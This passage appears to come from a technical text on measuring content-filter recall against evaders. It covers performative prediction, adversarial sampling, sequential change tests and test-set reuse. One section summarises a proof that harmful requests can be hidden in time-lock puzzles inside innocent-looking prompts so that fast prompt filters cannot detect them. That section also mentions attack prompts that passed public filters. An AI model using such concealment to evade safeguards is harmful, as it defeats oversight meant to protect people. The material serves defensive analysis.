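Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their framework doesn't require an adversary, and it includes strategic classification as a special case. Each model produces its own data distribution, and its true performance is its performance on that distribution. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the data responds to the model, whereas strategic classification starts from what people want.

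In this framework, a model is *stable* if it is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining would not change it. A model is *optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that results from its own deployment. Suppose a developer can choose between three filters on a platform where 80% of violating posts are text and 20% are images. One filter catches 95% of text violations and 20% of image violations, one does the reverse, and one catches 70% of both. If a filter is weak on one form, evaders switch to that form until it makes up 80% of violating posts. With the balanced filter they have no reason to switch, so the mix stays at 80% text.

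| Filter | Recall on the old traffic | Recall after evaders respond |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on text | 80% | 35% |
| Strong on images | 35% | 35% |
| Balanced | 70% | 70% |

A developer who chooses a filter using the old sample will pick the text filter and end up with a recall of 35%. If they then retrain on the new traffic, which is mostly images, they will get the image filter, which has a recall of 80% on the sample but 35% in use. The evaders go back to text, and the cycle repeats. The balanced filter is optimal but not stable, because the text filter would still look better on the traffic that the balanced filter produces.

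Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions. The three filters don't meet one of these, the smoothness condition, because changing the filter moves most of the traffic at once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews several variants of retraining, including regularised retraining, which limits how far the model can change in each round. But a stable model doesn't necessarily have good recall. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that an optimal model's loss is never higher than a stable model's, and it can be much lower.

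A filter's owner may not realize that evaders are adapting. In their overview *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe that performativity often looks like an ordinary shift in the data. In the example, each new filter starts at 80% and soon drops to 35%, which the owner could mistake for repeated bad luck with changing topics.

### Worst-case recall

In all of these models, recall after adaptation depends on how much effort the evader can afford. Worst-case recall makes that explicit. It is the lowest recall that an evader can bring about within a stated budget of effort. Write c(x, y) for the cost of changing item *x* into *y*, and B for the budget:

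worst-case recall = share of violating items *x* for which the filter removes every violating version *y* with c(x, y) ≤ B

When the evader's budget is zero, this measure equals ordinary recall. A larger budget can lower it but not raise it. A changed version of a post counts only if it still breaks the rule, since an evader gains nothing by making a post harmless.

The spam experiment comes close to calculating worst-case recall directly, because the simulated spammer knew the filter and searched for the fewest changes that would get a message past it. The ordinary filter's worst-case recall was 0% when the spammer could add 20 words and 15% when the spammer could swap 20 words for synonyms. A worst-case figure therefore means little without a description of which changes are allowed, how many, and what the evader is assumed to know.

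Sampling live traffic can't measure worst-case recall, however large the sample, because traffic contains only the changes that people have tried. Testers who set out to evade the filter can show that worst-case recall is low, since one passing version proves that an item can get through. If they fail, a more skilled tester might still succeed, so their results give only an upper limit on worst-case recall. A later section covers such tests on AI safeguards.

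Worst-case recall is also a poor forecast of recall on live traffic when few people try to evade the filter. If a filter has an ordinary recall of 90% and a worst-case recall of 10%, and 5% of violating content comes from evaders who use their full budget, its recall on live traffic is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%. That might satisfy a platform that cares about overall exposure, but the worst-case figure may matter more for a language model that could give one person serious help with a weapon.

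### The cryptographic limit on filtering language models

Worst-case recall can be close to zero for filters that check a user's prompt before it reaches a language model and that run much faster than the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some models, an evader can easily produce harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones.

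The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message so that anyone can prepare the puzzle quickly but opening it takes a set amount of computation. The evader locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random data, then uses that data to make the random choices needed to generate an innocent prompt. The resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the puzzle from the prompt, runs long enough to open it, and follows the hidden request. A filter that can't run that long can't distinguish the puzzle from real randomness.

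If a filter can't tell these harmful and innocent prompts apart, it must block both at practically the same rate. If it blocks 0.1% of the innocent ones, its recall on the harmful ones will be about 0.1%, and it can raise recall only by blocking more innocent users. The evader's computing power hardly matters, because producing a harmful prompt takes about as much computation as producing an innocent one.

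However, the theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also requires a very large number of possible innocent prompts and a filter much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider the speed condition realistic because companies usually want filters to be cheap and quick. Most importantly, they prove only that such models exist. The model in the proof has a special mode for opening puzzles, and the theorem doesn't establish that any particular commercial model can be exploited this way. The paper also reports small tests in which many known attack prompts got past two public filters. Those tests show that current filters are imperfect, but ordinary mistakes could explain the results just as well as the barrier in the theorem.

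The theorem also doesn't give a figure for recall on live traffic. If no one sends such prompts, the filter's recall may be 90%, and a random sample will estimate it correctly. If people do send them, labellers who read only the prompts will count them as innocent, and the estimate will be too high, for the reason given above. Labellers who also see the model's answers can avoid that mistake when the harm is plain from the answer.

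A second theorem concerns filters that read the model's answers. It holds even for filters that can run for longer than the model, but only when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. If the harm is easy to recognize, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Where the theorem applies, a labeller with no more computing power than the filter can't identify the harmful answers either, so auditors never count them as misses.

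Both theorems are about filters that work from outside the model. They don't cover filters that read the model's internal activations, such as the Gemini classifiers that Kramár and colleagues describe. A model that recovers a hidden request has to process it internally, so such a filter might detect it there, though the proof doesn't guarantee this.

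## Sampling live traffic while an adversary watches

An auditor can avoid relying on an old sample by drawing a new one from current traffic. Evaders may watch those draws too, and change what they post after each one. The estimated number of misses is still right on average if the auditor selects posts at random, in a way evaders can't predict, and makes each selection only after the post's content is fixed.

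### Why the count stays unbiased

Suppose the filter judges each item as it arrives and the platform logs the verdict. Only then does the auditor's software toss a coin that comes up heads with probability *p*. On heads, the item enters the sample. For item *i*, let m_i be 1 if the item is a miss and 0 otherwise, and let c_i be 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Each sampled miss counts as 1/p misses, so the estimated number of misses is

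Σ c_i × m_i ÷ p

Item *i* adds c_i × m_i ÷ p to the estimate and m_i to the true count. It therefore changes the error by

m_i × (c_i ÷ p − 1)

If the item isn't a miss, the change is zero. If it is a miss, the error rises by 1/p − 1 with probability *p* and falls by 1 with probability 1 − p. The average change is

p × (1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0

An evader can use everything they know about earlier draws to decide whether item *i* will be a miss, which sets m_i to 1 or 0. Either way, the expected change in the error is zero, because the coin toss that decides whether item *i* is sampled hasn't happened yet. The error therefore averages zero over the whole stream, however the evader behaves. A quantity whose expected next change is zero, whatever has happened so far, is called a martingale. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, prove the result for any category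 of items, against an adversary who has unlimited computing power and sees the full sample after every draw.

In the running example, sampling each of the million passed items independently with probability p = 0.5% selects about 5,000 of them, and each sampled miss counts as 200 misses in the estimate. Each miss among the passed items adds (1 − p) ÷ p, or 199, to the variance of the estimate. With 1,000 misses, the standard error is √199,000, or about 446 misses, the same as for a simple random sample of 5,000 items with no adversary watching.

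The auditor can also sample high-scoring items with a higher probability, or adjust the probability after looking at earlier results, as long as they fix and record it before each toss and weight the item accordingly. Oversampling suspicious items therefore remains valid when evaders are watching.

Evaders who watch the draws can make an unbiased estimate uninformative. Suppose an evader posts content that the filter misses, and stops once the auditor samples one of these posts or after 1,000 posts. In 99.3% of cases the auditor samples exactly one miss and estimates that there were 200, though the true number could be anything from 1 to 1,000. The estimate is unbiased because it and the true number both average 199, but it is nearly always 200, so it reveals very little about any particular case.

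### What breaks the guarantee

The argument fails if evaders can predict which posts will be sampled. If a platform selects posts by a fixed calculation on the post's ID number, an evader who works out the rule can create a harmless draft, check its ID, and add the violating content only if the post won't be sampled. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, evaders would have to abandon only one draft in 200, and the sample would contain none of their violating posts that the filter missed. The platform can prevent this by selecting posts with random numbers generated after the filter's verdict.

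A sampled item also has to stay the same until a labeller reads it. Authors who can tell that the auditor has selected their post can edit or delete it first, so the auditor needs a copy saved at the time of the filter's verdict. As before, the filter must treat sampled items like all others.

Finally, the auditor has to choose which threshold and version of the filter to evaluate before seeing the sample, because the proof assumes a fixed rule for which items count as misses. Choosing after seeing the sample breaks that assumption, and an evader can exploit this.

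### A strategy against thresholds

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe sampling as a game between two players, Adversary and Sampler. In each round Adversary submits an item, Sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and Adversary sees the result. Adversary tries to make the final sample as unrepresentative as possible.

In one example, Adversary submits numbers between 0 and 1, and Sampler keeps or skips each one. Adversary tracks a working range and always submits its midpoint, starting with 0.5. If Sampler keeps the number, Adversary moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. Suppose Sampler keeps 0.5, skips 0.75, skips 0.625 and keeps 0.5625. Both skipped numbers are larger than both kept ones. Each new number is larger than every number already kept and smaller than every number already skipped, so however long the game lasts, the sample consists of the smallest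 numbers in the stream.

Now suppose the numbers are the scores that a filter gives to violating posts, and the owner wants a threshold that catches 90% of them. Evaders can reverse the strategy, moving down after a sampled post and up after an unsampled one, so that the sampled posts have the highest scores. If they write 10,000 violating posts and the auditor samples 50, a threshold that catches 45 of the 50 will catch only those 45 posts out of the 10,000, so the recall will be 0.45% instead of the 90% the owner expects.

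The same strategy barely distorts the estimate for a filter whose threshold is already fixed. Suppose that threshold is 0.5. The first post scores exactly 0.5, and all the later ones fall on the same side of it, so the share of posts above 0.5 is nearly the same in the sample as in the full traffic. The shares differ greatly for a threshold just below the lowest sampled score, but nobody could have named that threshold in advance, because it depends on which posts were randomly sampled.

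The strategy also works against reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size *k* from a stream of unknown length. The sample starts with the first *k* items. After that, item *i* enters with probability *k/i* and replaces a random item in the sample. The adversary can't control which items drop out, but can still ensure that every item that enters is among the smallest in the stream. With a sample of 5,000 from a million items, about 31,500 items enter at some point, so the final sample comes entirely from the smallest 3% or so of items.

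This would be very difficult to carry out on a real filter. The evader would have to learn immediately whether the auditor had sampled each post, and make posts that receive exact scores. The range of usable scores halves with each post, so if scores are stored to six decimal places, the evader would run out of values after about 20 posts.

### Sample sizes for many questions

This limit on precision allows a guarantee. Suppose the auditor has a fixed list R of questions, each asking what share of the traffic has some property, such as a score below 0.7. The auditor wants every answer to be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a reservoir sample achieves this against any adversary if its size is at least

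k ≥ 2 × (ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) ÷ ε²

where |R| is the number of questions. For a single question, they show that the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−ε²k/2). With several questions, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. It is therefore enough to limit each one to δ ÷ |R|, and solving for *k* gives the formula.

The table uses ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05. The million questions are all the possible thresholds for a score with six decimal places. The figures in the first row come from standard inequalities for independent random samples.

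| | One question | A million thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic doesn't react to the draws | 4,600 items | 4,600 items |
| Adversary sees every draw | 18,400 items | 87,500 items |

If the traffic doesn't react, a sample large enough for one threshold is large enough for all of them. Against an adversary, a million thresholds need 4.7 times as many items as one, a modest increase for so many questions. The difference between the rows for a single question may come more from the proof method than from anything the adversary can do, since Ben-Eliezer and Yogev note that one question needs the same sample size in both cases, up to a constant factor.

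The formula is much less useful for rare violations, because ε is an absolute error in a share of traffic. In the running example, elusion is 0.1%, and 18,400 labels guarantee only that the estimate will be within two percentage points of that. An estimate of 0.1% would therefore be consistent with a true elusion of 2.1%, which would mean 21,000 misses and a recall of 30%. To estimate elusion to within 0.02 points, a relative error of 20%, the formula requires 184 million labels, but there are only a million items.

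Most of this excess comes from a step in the proof that allows for every item being in the category in question. Freedman's inequality, a standard martingale inequality, accounts for the fact that misses are rare and only they contribute to the error. If there are at most 1,000 misses, it requires about 164,000 labels for the same 20% error, roughly twice the 88,000 from the ordinary planning formula. The number of labels needed to measure rare violations therefore remains practical even when an adversary watches the draws.

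Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove a lower bound. For thresholds, a reservoir sample can fail if it is smaller than a constant times ln|R| ÷ ln *n*, where *n* is the length of the stream, so the required sample size must grow with the number of thresholds. But they don't calculate the constant, and their proof applies only when the number of possible scores is enormous, at least 10⁴⁹⁷ for a stream of a million items. The bound therefore doesn't show that an auditor with a six-decimal score needs anywhere near 87,500 items.

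Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, replaced ln|R| with a quantity called the Littlestone dimension, *d*. It measures how long an adversary can keep a game like the bisecting one going. In each round the adversary names an item and somebody answers yes or no. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which, whatever the answers, some question on the list still fits all of them. Alon and colleagues prove that a sample size of

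k = C × (d + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

is enough, where C is a constant they don't specify. They also prove that if *d* is infinite, no fixed sample size works for streams of every length.

For a million thresholds, *d* is 19, so the new formula saves little, if anything. It helps more with lists of questions that are long but simple. Suppose an auditor wants to know, for every post on the platform, what share of traffic consists of copies of it. That could mean billions of questions, but *d* is only 1, because a single answer of yes identifies the post and so determines the answers to all the other questions.

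An auditor may only need one example of every form of content that makes up a share ε of traffic, so that labellers can see what is getting through, rather than an accurate estimate of each share. Alon and colleagues show that the required sample then grows roughly as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², which makes it much smaller when ε is small. For one form named in advance, the calculation is simple even against an adversary. If evaders post 1,000 items that the filter misses, and each has a 0.5% chance of selection, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

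### Detecting a change from week to week

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a reservoir sample needs to be only slightly larger to stay representative throughout the stream, not just at the end. But the sample represents all traffic since the stream began, so if evaders change tactics after 20 weeks, new traffic makes up only about a twentieth of the reservoir a week later. To detect a change quickly, the auditor needs a separate sample for each period.

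If the earlier shift that lowers recall from 90% to 69% raises weekly misses from 1,000 to 3,100, a weekly sample of 5,000 passed items would contain about 5 misses before the shift and 15 or 16 after it.

Suppose the auditor finds 15 misses. The estimated recall is about 70%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 58% to 80%. This slightly overlaps the interval of 79.4% to 96.5% for a typical earlier sample with 5 misses. An auditor who waited for the intervals to separate might therefore do nothing, even though only about one sample in 4,000 would contain 15 or more misses if elusion were still 0.1%. To detect a change, the auditor should test for one directly instead of checking whether the intervals overlap.

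A simple test is to raise an alarm when the number of misses in a week's sample reaches a set threshold. The table compares three sample sizes, with thresholds chosen to give each about the same false-alarm rate.

| Labels per week | Expected misses before | Expected misses after | Alarm at | False alarms per normal week | Chance of alarm per week after the shift | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
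| 500 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 20% | 4.9 weeks |
| 2,000 | 2 | 6.2 | 6 | 1.7% | 58% | 1.7 weeks |
| 5,000 | 5 | 15.5 | 11 | 1.4% | 90% | 1.1 weeks |

With 500 labels, more than half of the samples taken after the shift would contain one miss or none, like most samples from before it. The auditor would use about 2,500 labels in total before the alarm instead of 5,500. But the filter lets through an extra 2,100 violating items every week, so the longer wait means about 10,000 extra misses instead of 2,300.

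The table assumes the shift happens at the start of a week. If it happens halfway through, that week's sample of 5,000 will contain about 10 misses on average, and the chance of an alarm is below 50%. Shorter periods avoid mixing old and new traffic, but each has fewer labels.

Pinterest compares weekly averages of its daily estimates. Dobi and colleagues calculate the smallest relative change in prevalence that such a comparison would detect 80% of the time:

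smallest detectable change ≈ 0.76 × h ÷ θ

Here θ is the usual prevalence and h is the half-width of one day's 95% confidence interval. The reported values for three policy areas, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, are 5% to 6.5%. In the running example, an auditor with 5,000 random labels a day could detect a change in elusion of about 67%, which is enough to detect the shift above, which triples elusion, but not a 50% rise.

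The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case. If the correlation were 0.5 between consecutive days and halved with each further day, the smallest detectable change in the example would rise from 67% to about 104%. They find that in many policy areas, changes in topics and inconsistent labelling cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does, and adding labels doesn't reduce the variation from either. After an alarm, they therefore have the same items labelled again and send the most influential violations to experts before accepting that a change is real.

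### Tests that allow continuous checking

At a false-alarm rate of 1.4% a week, an auditor has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the alarm level from 11 misses to 14 reduces that chance to about 4%, but it also reduces the chance of catching the shift in its first week from 90% to 68%. The level is right only for the planned number of checks, so an auditor who looks at the results daily, or keeps going for a second year, will have more false alarms than planned.

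Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. They instead use e-processes, which remain valid however often the auditor checks the results and whatever the auditor's reason for stopping.

An e-process works like a series of bets against the hypothesis under test. In the running example, the hypothesis is that elusion is no higher than 0.1%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that elusion has risen to 0.31%, its level after the shift. Each label multiplies the stake by how much more likely the result would be at 0.31% than at 0.1%:

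- A miss multiplies the stake by 0.0031 ÷ 0.001, or about 3.1.
- Any other result multiplies it by 0.9969 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.998.

If elusion is 0.1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. If elusion is lower, the auditor should expect to lose. In both cases, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. An auditor who raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. As with the coin argument, this holds even if evaders react to every draw, because it requires only that each new label has at most a 0.1% chance of being a miss, given everything that has happened so far.

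If the auditor starts betting at the moment of the shift, the stake reaches 20 after about 2,500 labels on average. That takes half a week at 5,000 labels a week and five weeks at 500. Labeling faster shortens the wait, but the number of labels needed to detect this shift stays about the same.

A later shift causes a problem because the auditor keeps losing bets while the filter is working normally. After ten normal weeks of 5,000 labels, the stake would typically have fallen to around 10⁻²¹, and it would take about seven weeks of the new traffic to reach 20.

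Zhou and colleagues solve this with a change-point version based on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The auditor divides the original stake among separate series of bets that start at different times. Suppose one series starts each week, with half the stake for the first week, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third, and so on. These shares add to 1, so the limit on false alarms still holds. If the shift comes after ten weeks, the series for week 11 starts with 1/132 of the stake and can raise the alarm on its own after about 6,000 labels, a little over a week.

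The auditor also has to guess the new elusion to set the multipliers. In another version, Zhou and colleagues update this guess from the labels seen so far. In their experiments, this version combined with the change-point method found failures most reliably.

The auditor in those experiments searches for types of input on which an AI system performs badly, choosing each test based on earlier results. The experiments did not involve monitoring traffic for changes. In one case, the system extracted information on 28 topics from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on its worst topic. The auditor learned to concentrate on the topics with low agreement. In simulations, an audit that was given the location of the failure in advance could prove it with 15 to 25 labels.

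An auditor could test a content filter in the same way. Suppose the hypothesis is that the filter catches at least 80% of every sizeable form of violating content, and the auditor bets that it catches only 40% of a suspicious form. Each miss multiplies the stake by 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, and each catch halves it. Three misses in a row would raise the stake to 27 times its starting value, enough to reject the hypothesis. This would reveal a weakness in the filter but wouldn't give its recall because, as Zhou and colleagues note, cases chosen because they look difficult can't be used to estimate average performance.

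*Who Drifted* (2026) compares these methods with common alternatives in systems where one language model judges another's output, and tests whether a monitor can tell which of the two has changed. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. Page–Hinkley, an older method, stayed within its intended error rate after calibration on 60 clean streams, but missed a subtle change. The e-process needed no calibration and detected every change that it had enough checking items to detect. A filter audit needs a similar check on its labellers, since a rise in apparent misses could come from a labelling model that has become stricter.

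The guarantee doesn't help if the hypothesis is false from the start. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), change-point tests of this type raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real streams of forecasts, at every threshold tried, because the data didn't meet the tests' assumptions. An auditor could have the same problem when testing whether elusion is at most 0.1% on a platform where it often drifts to 0.12% for reasons unrelated to evasion. With enough labels, the test will correctly raise an alarm, but the alarm won't mean that evaders have found a new method. The auditor can allow for ordinary variation by testing a higher figure, such as 0.15%, and can run the test on past traffic to see how often it would have raised an alarm.

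Monitoring the filter's inputs or scores for any change creates more of these unwanted alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports 800 test runs on four safety classifiers. The detectors detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised false alarms on 5.6% of matching streams without a shift. But a detected shift may be harmless. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes detecting any change from detecting a loss of performance, and argues that benign changes shouldn't trigger costly interventions. It also recommends confidence sequences, intervals that the auditor can update after every label. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every update, whereas an ordinary interval has that chance only at one planned sample size.

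Machine labels could shorten the delay. *CENTRY* (2026) describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many machine labels with a few true ones and still limits false alarms. The method extends the prediction-powered inference described earlier, so it probably has the same weakness when violations are rare.

An auditor may also want to know how likely the next miss is to be of a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next output contains a substantively new kind of failure. The limit holds even if the developer keeps testing until satisfied. For a filter, it would help an auditor judge whether a few dozen misses cover the main ways content is currently getting through.

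### From this week to the next

None of these methods can predict future recall from a fresh sample. Suppose evaders switch to a new form every Monday, and the owner needs a week to label the sample and update the filter. Each weekly sample gives an accurate estimate of that week's recall, perhaps 69%. But each update improves recall on a form the evaders have already abandoned, so the next week's recall is 69% again.

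Zhou and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose an auditor has a budget of *m* tests, and somebody wants to declare before test *m* that the audit will find no failure. Any procedure that makes this declaration wrongly at most 5% of the time will also make it rightly at most 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing, because an auditor who adapts may choose later tests that are nothing like the earlier ones. The theorem concerns auditors, but evaders can also change tactics at any time, so past samples can't rule out a sudden fall in recall either.

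A forecast therefore needs an assumption about how quickly evaders can change their content. If recall is 90% this week, and at most 5% of violating content can change form within a week, then recall next week will be at least 85%, even if the filter catches none of the changed content. The auditor would have to base that 5% on something other than this week's sample, such as how quickly evaders have changed their content in the past.

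## When the filter's owner learns the sample

The filter's developer often sees the evaluation sample and, like evaders, can learn it. Suppose the developer in the running example puts the five misses that the auditor found on a blocklist and reruns the filter on the same sample. The filter now misses nothing in the sample, so measured recall is 100%. But each of the five stood for 200 misses in the traffic, and the developer has blocked only one of each 200. The filter therefore catches only 9,005 of the 10,000 violating items in the traffic, and true recall is 90.05%.

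A more careful developer would retrain the filter to catch similar posts as well. If each of the five resembles 49 others, the filter catches 250 more items and true recall rises to 92.5%. The recall estimated from the old sample is again 100%, so it can't be used to tell a real improvement from a blocklist. The two would be hard to tell apart even with a fresh sample of 5,000 passed items, which would contain about five misses after the blocklist and about four after the retraining.

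### How a test set misleads an honest developer

A developer can fit a filter to the sample without looking at the items. A random sample of 5,000 items from all traffic contains about 50 violating ones. Suppose a developer uses those 50 to compare twenty versions of a filter, each with a true recall of 90%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 97% on average. Among a thousand such versions, at least one would almost certainly score 100%. Real versions share many mistakes, so the best score is usually less inflated than this.

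That much would happen even if the developer had finished all the versions before seeing any scores. The problem can get much worse when the developer is adaptive, meaning that they use earlier scores to design the next version. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated this with an attack on machine learning competitions like those on Kaggle, where teams submit predictions for hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item.

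Each of the kept lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, 1,000 random lists should raise the score from 50% to about 61%. On any other labels, the vote would be right half the time. Blum and Hardt found this pattern in a simulation with 4,000 labels used for the leaderboard and 8,000 held back.

An analyst can get a similar result by following an ordinary routine. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest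 into a classifier that scored over 63% on the test set. A filter developer does much the same thing by keeping each new feature that improves the score on the audit sample.

The damage grows with the number of filter versions, *k*, that the developer scores on the sample of *n* items. According to *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017), the expected error grows as √(log k ÷ n) if the developer fixes all the versions in advance. If each version can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow at least as fast as √(k ÷ n). Going from 10 versions to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by 10. For recall, *n* is the number of violating items in the sample, so an auditor with 5,000 labels may have an *n* of only 50.

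### The limit on answering adaptive questions

An auditor could try to protect the sample by altering the scores slightly before releasing them. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that, with *n* sampled items, no computationally efficient method of this kind can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about n², which is roughly the number that known efficient methods can answer. If the questioner fixes the questions in advance, the number that can be answered accurately can grow almost exponentially with *n*.

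In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the questioner knows what the population looks like but not which items the auditor drew, and reconstructs the sample from the auditor's answers. The method borrows from fingerprinting codes, which let film distributors mark each customer's copy and trace a pirated version to someone who leaked it. Each round of about *n*² questions reveals one sampled item. After almost *n* rounds, the questioner knows nearly the whole sample and can find questions that the auditor will answer very inaccurately.

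The proof makes the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also requires items with many attributes, as posts and conversations have. But the questioner in the proof is deliberately hostile, and few developers tuning a filter would ask such questions. The theorem describes how the limit grows with *n* but doesn't give a safe number of questions for a sample of 50 violating items.

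### Ways to reuse a sample

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for analysts who need to use a test set repeatedly. To apply it to recall, the developer would keep one set of labelled violating items for training, and the auditor would keep another set, the holdout, out of the developer's sight. The auditor would then handle each new version as follows:

1. Calculate the version's recall on both sets.
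2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, return the training figure. The auditor adds random noise to the threshold, so the developer can't tell exactly how close the figures were.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout figure with some noise added, deduct one from a budget, and draw part of the threshold's noise again.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 2, the developer already knows the training figure and learns only that the holdout figure is close to it. The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can affect the answers. The developer therefore learns little about individual items and can't fit the filter closely to them.

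When Dwork and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment with a threshold of 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted the test set. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to about 4 points, because the method returns the training accuracy whenever it differs from the test accuracy by less than the threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the method still let the analyst find a good classifier.

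The proven guarantee requires far more data than these experiments used. For small budgets, the sample size in the theorem works out to

n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) ÷ τ²

where B is the budget, *m* is the number of versions, τ is the permitted error and β is the permitted chance of failure. For 100 versions, a budget of ten, an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the auditor would need 55 million violating items. Dwork and colleagues note that the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiments worked with 10,000 test examples. An auditor who uses less data than the theorem requires is relying on those experiments, which didn't involve rare violations.

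A change in traffic can also use up the budget quickly. If evaders have moved to forms that are missing from the training set, nearly every version will score much worse on a recent holdout. Each question will then use one unit of the auditor's budget, even if the developer hasn't overfitted.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set step. Suppose the step is 2 points and the best recall so far is 90%. If the next version scores 91.5%, the developer still sees 90%. If the one after that scores 92.6%, the developer sees 92%, because the Ladder rounds scores to a multiple of the step. With a 2-point step, the displayed score can improve at most 50 times, however many versions the developer submits, so the developer learns little about the sample.

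The Ladder avoids the hardness result because it guarantees only that the best score on display is close to the true performance of the best version so far, not that every version's score is accurate. With a well-chosen step, the error is at most about (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3), so halving it takes roughly eight times as many items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the required sample also grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. If a company's teams submit versions separately, they should therefore share a single Ladder.

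Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own step, requiring an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference between two classifiers. Their majority-vote attack on this version produced only a small bias. They then applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where the public leaderboard used 3,600 items. The protection left the rankings nearly the same as Kaggle's own.

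An auditor can reveal even less by answering only "pass" or "fail". Dwork and colleagues explain that short answers help because ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations. Across all those combinations, a developer with any fixed strategy could submit only about a thousand different versions. The auditor therefore needs a sample large enough to be right about every version at once, as if the developer had written them in advance.

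The table compares how many violating items are needed to keep errors within 5 points with 95% confidence. The first three rows use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, and the last two use the published guarantees.

| Method | 10 versions | 100 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes all versions in advance | 1,200 | 1,700 | 2,100 |
| Auditor answers only pass or fail | 2,100 | 14,600 | 139,000 |
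| Auditor uses a fresh sample for each version | 12,000 | 166,000 | 2.1 million |
| Ladder (best score only) | 218,000 | 283,000 | 347,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of ten | 41 million | 55 million | 69 million |

These bounds are pessimistic. For a single filter with 90% recall, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 violating items, while the ordinary planning formula requires 138. The Ladder's bound also allows for scores anywhere from 0 to 100%, so it overstates the number of items needed for a filter that starts at 90%.

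Even so, reusing a sample takes fewer items when there are many versions to test. For 100 versions, fresh samples need fewer items than the Ladder's guarantee, but for 1,000 versions they need about six times as many. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) reports a similar pattern for another method that adds noise. The method's proven bounds beat simply using a separate part of the data each time only when both the dataset and the number of adaptive rounds are large.

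When violations are rare, every method in the table requires many labels. The running example has only 10,000 violating items in a million, and most of the table's entries exceed that total. Even pass-or-fail answers for ten versions would require labeling about 215,000 randomly sampled items.

In practice, people overfit shared test sets less than the worst case suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image collections. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for such limited overfitting is that analysts who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder.

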